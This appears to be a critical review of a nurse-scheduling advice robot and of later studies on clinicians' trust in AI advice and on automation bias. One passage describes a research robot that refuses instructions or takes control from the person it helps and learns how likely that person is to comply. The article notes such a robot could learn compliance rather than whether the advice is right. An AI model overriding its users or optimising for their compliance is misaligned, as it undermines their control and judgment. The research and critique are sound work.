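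Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied people with less knowledge of their own to rely on. Participants answered difficult reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with a chatbot or another adviser. Across four experiments, participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation followed a consistently right chatbot 67 percent of the time and a consistently wrong one 21 percent of the time. Without that feedback, participants followed the consistently right chatbot 38 percent of the time and the consistently wrong one 48 percent of the time.

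Nobody told the clinicians which suggestions were bad, but they still did much better, probably because they knew the job and could see the whole floor. Their results may not apply to new nurses, or to bad advice whose faults do not show on the whiteboard.

### What acceptance measures

Gombolay and colleagues caution that a high acceptance rate does not prove the advice was good. The clinicians worked in the same department as the nurses who trained the software, so acceptance partly measures whether colleagues agree. Nobody can tell whether 88 percent is close to the best any adviser could achieve without knowing how often the training nurses agreed with one another.

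The test also compared only the policy's highest-ranked suggestions with its lowest-ranked ones. A much simpler program that gave each patient an empty bed and the least busy nurse might have done nearly as well. To find out how well the policy could rank options of similar quality, the team would have had to offer its second- or third-ranked suggestions too, or suggestions from another experienced nurse.

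The experiment also cannot show whether the advice improved anyone's decisions, because every session included advice. The team could have added sessions without advice and compared how long patients waited for a bed or an operating room, since the hospital's own study of delays had already measured such waits in the same simulation.

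## The trial on the hospital floor and what later studies add

After the simulation experiment, the team took the robot to the hospital's real labor floor for three hours, in what Gombolay and colleagues call a pilot demonstration. They wanted to see whether the system's parts worked together, and did not try to measure whether the floor ran better. Several of those parts were new. In the simulation, the program gave the software complete information about the state of the floor. On the real floor, the software had to get that information from a handwritten whiteboard and pick out the nurse's question in a noisy room.

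### From the whiteboard to the answer

When a nurse wants to know where to move the patient in room 1A, the robot first photographs the whiteboard to get a current copy. The software removes colored writing, the header row and the room labels, then marks the points where the brightness changes sharply. It finds the grid with a Hough transform, in which each marked point counts toward every straight line that could pass through it. The lines with the highest counts are probably the ones ruled on the board. The software adjusts these lines to make the row heights more equal and cuts the picture into cells.

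Neural networks then read the cells. The team trained the network for numbers on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For nurses' names, the team collected 28 handwritten alphabets, turned them into fonts, and used the fonts to generate a large set of training images. This network had to choose among only 15 names, all known in advance. The team assumed that someone would enter new patients' names, which are not known in advance, when the patients arrived.

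In a test before the pilot, the network recognized 83.7 percent of handwritten names. Gombolay and colleagues also give an "average accuracy" of 97.8 percent without defining it. This is probably an average over 15 yes-or-no judgments, one for each name. If the network reads "Ana" as "Beth", it is wrong about Ana and wrong about Beth, but it gets credit for correctly ruling out the other 13 names. With 16.3 percent of names misread, the average is:

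$$1 - \frac{2 \times 0.163}{15} = 0.978$$

This matches the published figure, which makes the system look more accurate than it was. If 15 names were equally common, a program that read every name as "Ana" would be right only one time in 15 but would score about 88 percent by the same measure.

The lower figure is the one that matters on the floor. If the board shows a nurse's name beside each of 20 patients, the software will misread about three of the names. Each mistake moves a patient from one nurse's count to another's, so the policy has the wrong count for both. A nurse with two patients could then appear to have room for another.

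In the pilot, the software showed people what it had read so they could confirm it. This was a sensible precaution, but it gave someone on a busy floor the extra job of catching errors in about one name in six. The team does not report how long the checking took or how many mistakes got through.

Once the board has been entered, the nurse presses a button on a laptop and asks her question aloud. The team used CMU Sphinx, an open-source speech recognition program, and gave it a list of question templates, such as where to move the patient in a given room or whom a given nurse should care for. They filled the templates with every known room and name and set the program to favor those phrases.

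To work out which question the nurse asked, the software then removes the room number or name from the transcript and compares the rest with each template, counting the single-character changes needed to turn one into the other. If the nurse leaves out "the" before "patient", for example, the question is four changes from the right template, three for the letters and one for the space. The software picks the closest template, unless that template needs a room number and the nurse gave a name, in which case it tries the next closest.

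The question also limits which actions the learned policy can choose. Because the nurse asked where to move a patient, the software excludes any action that would change a nurse's assignment. The robot then speaks the policy's top choice from the remaining actions.

The pilot system also waited for nurses to ask a question, whereas in the simulation experiment it interrupted people with suggestions. Waiting is easier on a busy nurse, but it means the pilot did not test the team's larger idea of a robot that takes the initiative.

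### Ten questions in three hours

A physician, a resource nurse and a labor nurse used the robot, asking it ten questions in total. Seven led to a successful exchange, and three failed because of background noise.

With only ten questions, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent. Gombolay and colleagues do not say whether anyone followed the robot's advice or whether the seven answers were good. They did not measure patient outcomes or the staff's workload, and three hours is too short to show how people would use the robot once the novelty wore off.

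The noise is a practical problem because a labor floor is likely to be loudest when the resource nurse most needs help. Typing the question would avoid the problem but remove one reason to use a robot that people can talk to.

The physician thought the robot could spread work more evenly, because in some hospitals junior nurses get the next patient while senior nurses are allowed to keep just one. The software might well do this, partly because its published features include the number of patients each nurse has but happen to omit seniority. It therefore could not learn to favor senior nurses, even if the nurses who trained it did, but it also could not learn to give a difficult patient to a more experienced nurse.

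The other two users saw the robot as a way to teach. The resource nurse said that new nurses may not understand the "constraints and complexities of the role" and could practice with the robot until the decisions became second nature. The labor nurse called it a possible educational tool. Gombolay and colleagues included this idea in their plans for future work, citing early evidence that the same learning method could tutor people in a military training game. They also proposed a study lasting days or weeks to see how the staff's relationship with the system changed and let the software keep learning from new decisions.

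### What the press reported

The robot's 90 percent acceptance rate comes from the simulation, though many readers of the press coverage would have thought it came from a working ward. Gombolay and colleagues published no acceptance rate for the real floor.

In the experiments, clinicians clicked a button to accept the robot's advice about simulated patients. The confusion about this began with the university's own release, in which MIT News described a robot advising nurses and doctors "as they made decisions on a labor floor" and mentioned a simulation only in connection with the missile-defense game. CNN's Sara Ashley O'Brien went further, writing in a passage quoted by MIT News that 90 percent of the time the robot "made suggestions that doctors and nurses carried out".

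The release also attributes the comment about spreading work evenly to a nurse, when it came from the physician. It quotes Gombolay as saying that the robot could learn to coordinate a schedule on the labor floor just by watching people work, but the software had learned only from the simulation and relied on features that the team had chosen.

Dana Kulić, a robotics researcher at the University of Waterloo, told MIT News that the technology could quickly spread good solutions from research hospitals to regional ones. The learned policy can handle a floor with a different number of rooms, but the designers would have to learn about a second hospital's special equipment, and its nurses might have different habits.

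Julie Shah, whose hopes for the system were more modest, told the Boston Globe that giving easier decisions to a machine would let people concentrate on the ones that need human judgment and experience. The labor-floor system was built to advise on whatever decision came up, without separating the easy ones from the hard ones.

### Gombolay's later experiments

Gombolay and colleagues end the 2018 paper by suggesting that people forgive a robot's mistakes because they become more tolerant of an adviser as it becomes more humanlike. In an earlier manufacturing experiment by Gombolay's group, who assigned the tasks affected people's opinion of a robot teammate more than their opinion of a human one. In the labor-floor simulation, people's opinions of the robot changed less than their opinions of the computer. The paper also suggests that a more humanlike robot than the Nao might help people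 notice when its advice changes.

Natarajan and Gombolay studied part of this question in *Effects of Anthropomorphism and Accountability on Trust in Human Robot Interaction* (2020), after Gombolay had moved to Georgia Tech. *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) reports that they found people who saw a robot as more humanlike also tended to trust it more. This correlation does not show which comes first, since people may see a robot as more humanlike because they already trust it. Greater trust also does not make people better at noticing bad advice, and it could easily make them worse.

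Gombolay's group then studied whether explanations help. In *Design of Human-Aware Robotic Decision Support Systems*, Natarajan, Xue and colleagues had 36 people play Mastermind through an online research platform. In this game, the player works out a secret four-color code. Each person played one round alone, one with suggestions from a robot, and one with suggestions plus an explanation. The explanation gave the robot's confidence, the factors that most influenced its choice, or a case in which it would have chosen differently.

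Explanations of the most important factors led people who played well without help to accept bad advice less often and to reject good advice less often. Weaker players also rejected good advice less often, but they were no better at spotting bad advice. The results are preliminary, and if the groups were of equal size, each combination of explanation and skill level had only about six people. Still, the results fit the idea that people need some skill of their own to judge advice.

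The same paper cites the labor-floor study as evidence that a robot's physical presence can foster trust and appropriate reliance among experts. That claim is too strong, because the study found little difference between the robot and the computer in trust or overall errors.

In later work, the group had the robot adapt to the person it was helping. *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation* (Natarajan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) used a game in which a person steers a robot across a frozen lake on a grid of 64 squares. Both can see whether nearby squares are slippery, but both make mistakes, and fog hides part of the lake from the person. The robot can follow an instruction, refuse it or take control, and the person can then accept or oppose what it did.

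To decide when to step in, the robot estimates how likely this particular person is to go along with it. In simplified form, if it begins with no opinion and the person has accepted *a* of its interventions and opposed *b*, the estimate is:

$$\frac{a + 1}{a + b + 2}$$

Someone who accepts three interventions and opposes one gets an estimate of 4/6, or 67 percent. The robot uses these estimates to simulate what would happen if it intervened now, and chooses the action that seems best for the team.

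In two experiments, with 30 and 28 people, the group found that people's preferences and the team's score varied with how the robot intervened, and that the adaptive robot improved the score, people's trust and their willingness to comply (p < 0.001 for each). A similar robot could help a resource nurse, who might want advice only when the floor is full. But the robot in the experiments could calculate whether an intervention helped because the game has a known score. Without such a score on the labor floor, a robot could learn that a nurse tends to comply with its advice without learning whether she should comply.

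### What clinicians want from robots

Research on clinicians' trust in robots is still sparse. In *Enhancing trust in healthcare robotics*, Müller, Islertas and colleagues (2026) searched three databases for studies published from 2015 to 2025 in which medical staff interacted with a robot and researchers measured the staff's trust in it. They found three, including the 2016 version of the labor-floor study, which had 17 participants.

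The other two studies offer little evidence about advice. In Estonia, staff at a nursing care clinic worked with a mobile robot for two weeks. The share who called it trustworthy rose from 55 to 60 percent, but 20 people answered the first questionnaire and only five answered the second, so the 60 percent is three people. In the French study, a hidden operator controlled the robot, and the 30 healthcare workers trusted it more when the researchers introduced it as a character instead of a machine, and when its face was more expressive.

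Müller and colleagues recommend building trust through training, good advice, expressive faces and personal introductions. Faces and introductions are questionable for a robot that gives advice, because they would raise trust equally whether the advice was good or bad.

In interviews, nurses put more weight on keeping control. For *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement, Professional Accountability* (2026), Sengul, Yilmaz Akyaz and colleagues held focus groups with 38 intensive-care nurses at two Istanbul hospitals. The nurses discussed scenarios that included a persuasive but misleading recommendation from an AI system. They considered AI advice useful only if they could question, check, delay or override it. Several said this was because a nurse who followed bad advice would be to blame if it harmed a patient.

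Tan, Chan and Taye (2026), in *Inpatient Nurses’ Anticipatory Perspectives on Assistive Robots*, found similar views among 16 nurses in Singapore, who would accept robots only if nurses kept their clinical judgment and the robots fitted into their work. The nurses were thinking mostly of robots that carry supplies or lift patients.

The labor-floor system meets the main demand, since a person decides whether to accept each suggestion. But these nurses were mostly young, had little experience with such systems, and were predicting how they would act. One of the Istanbul nurses said she never applies anything she has not seen for herself, but experiments that gave clinicians wrong advice suggest that many do not meet that standard.

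### When the advice is wrong and hard to check

The sharpest contrast with the labor-floor result comes from radiology. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The radiologists' accuracy depended heavily on the suggestion:

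| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong in more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. By comparison, labor-floor participants who had just switched from good advice to bad accepted 16 of 100 bad suggestions.

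Two differences between the tasks probably explain much of this gap. A resource nurse can see on the whiteboard that a room is occupied, but a radiologist has to interpret an image, and the suggestion may change what she sees in it. The bad advice on the labor floor also came for whole sessions at a time, while the radiologists saw occasional errors among mostly correct suggestions. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarizes research that supports the first explanation, showing that people defer to software more when its output is harder to check.

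Seeing the relevant data is not always enough. In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to judge how likely ten patients were to need emergency care. Participants always saw the patient's vital signs and lab results. Depending on the condition, they also saw an AI prediction, notes pointing out relevant data, both or neither.

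Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that accurate predictions improved participants' performance by 50 to 60 percent and the most inaccurate ones worsened it by more than 100 percent. These percentages measure how well participants' ratings of concern matched the patients' condition, not how many emergencies they missed. The notes made little difference, even when they pointed to data that did not support the prediction.

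Morey and colleagues conclude that researchers should test people and AI together, on cases where the AI does well, badly and somewhere in between. The labor-floor team had tested people and software together years earlier, but only with the policy's best and worst suggestions.

Physicians can also make mistakes when using AI is optional. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations for a randomly chosen half of the physicians. About 70 percent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

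Physicians shown error-free recommendations scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those shown recommendations with the planted errors scored 73.3 percent. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). That difference is an average over all six cases. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points.

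None of these experiments compared a robot with a screen, so they neither support nor contradict the finding that the robot made little difference on the simulated floor. They do count against a broader reading of that study, that expertise alone protects people from bad advice. Experience helped the radiologists, but they were still quite vulnerable to bad advice.

These findings are also relevant to the suggestion that the robot could train new nurses. The least experienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions most often, and a new nurse would have less basis than her colleagues for rejecting a poor assignment. Experienced nurses noticed when the software failed to account for the room with cardiac monitoring, but a nurse who had learned the job from the software might miss that error.
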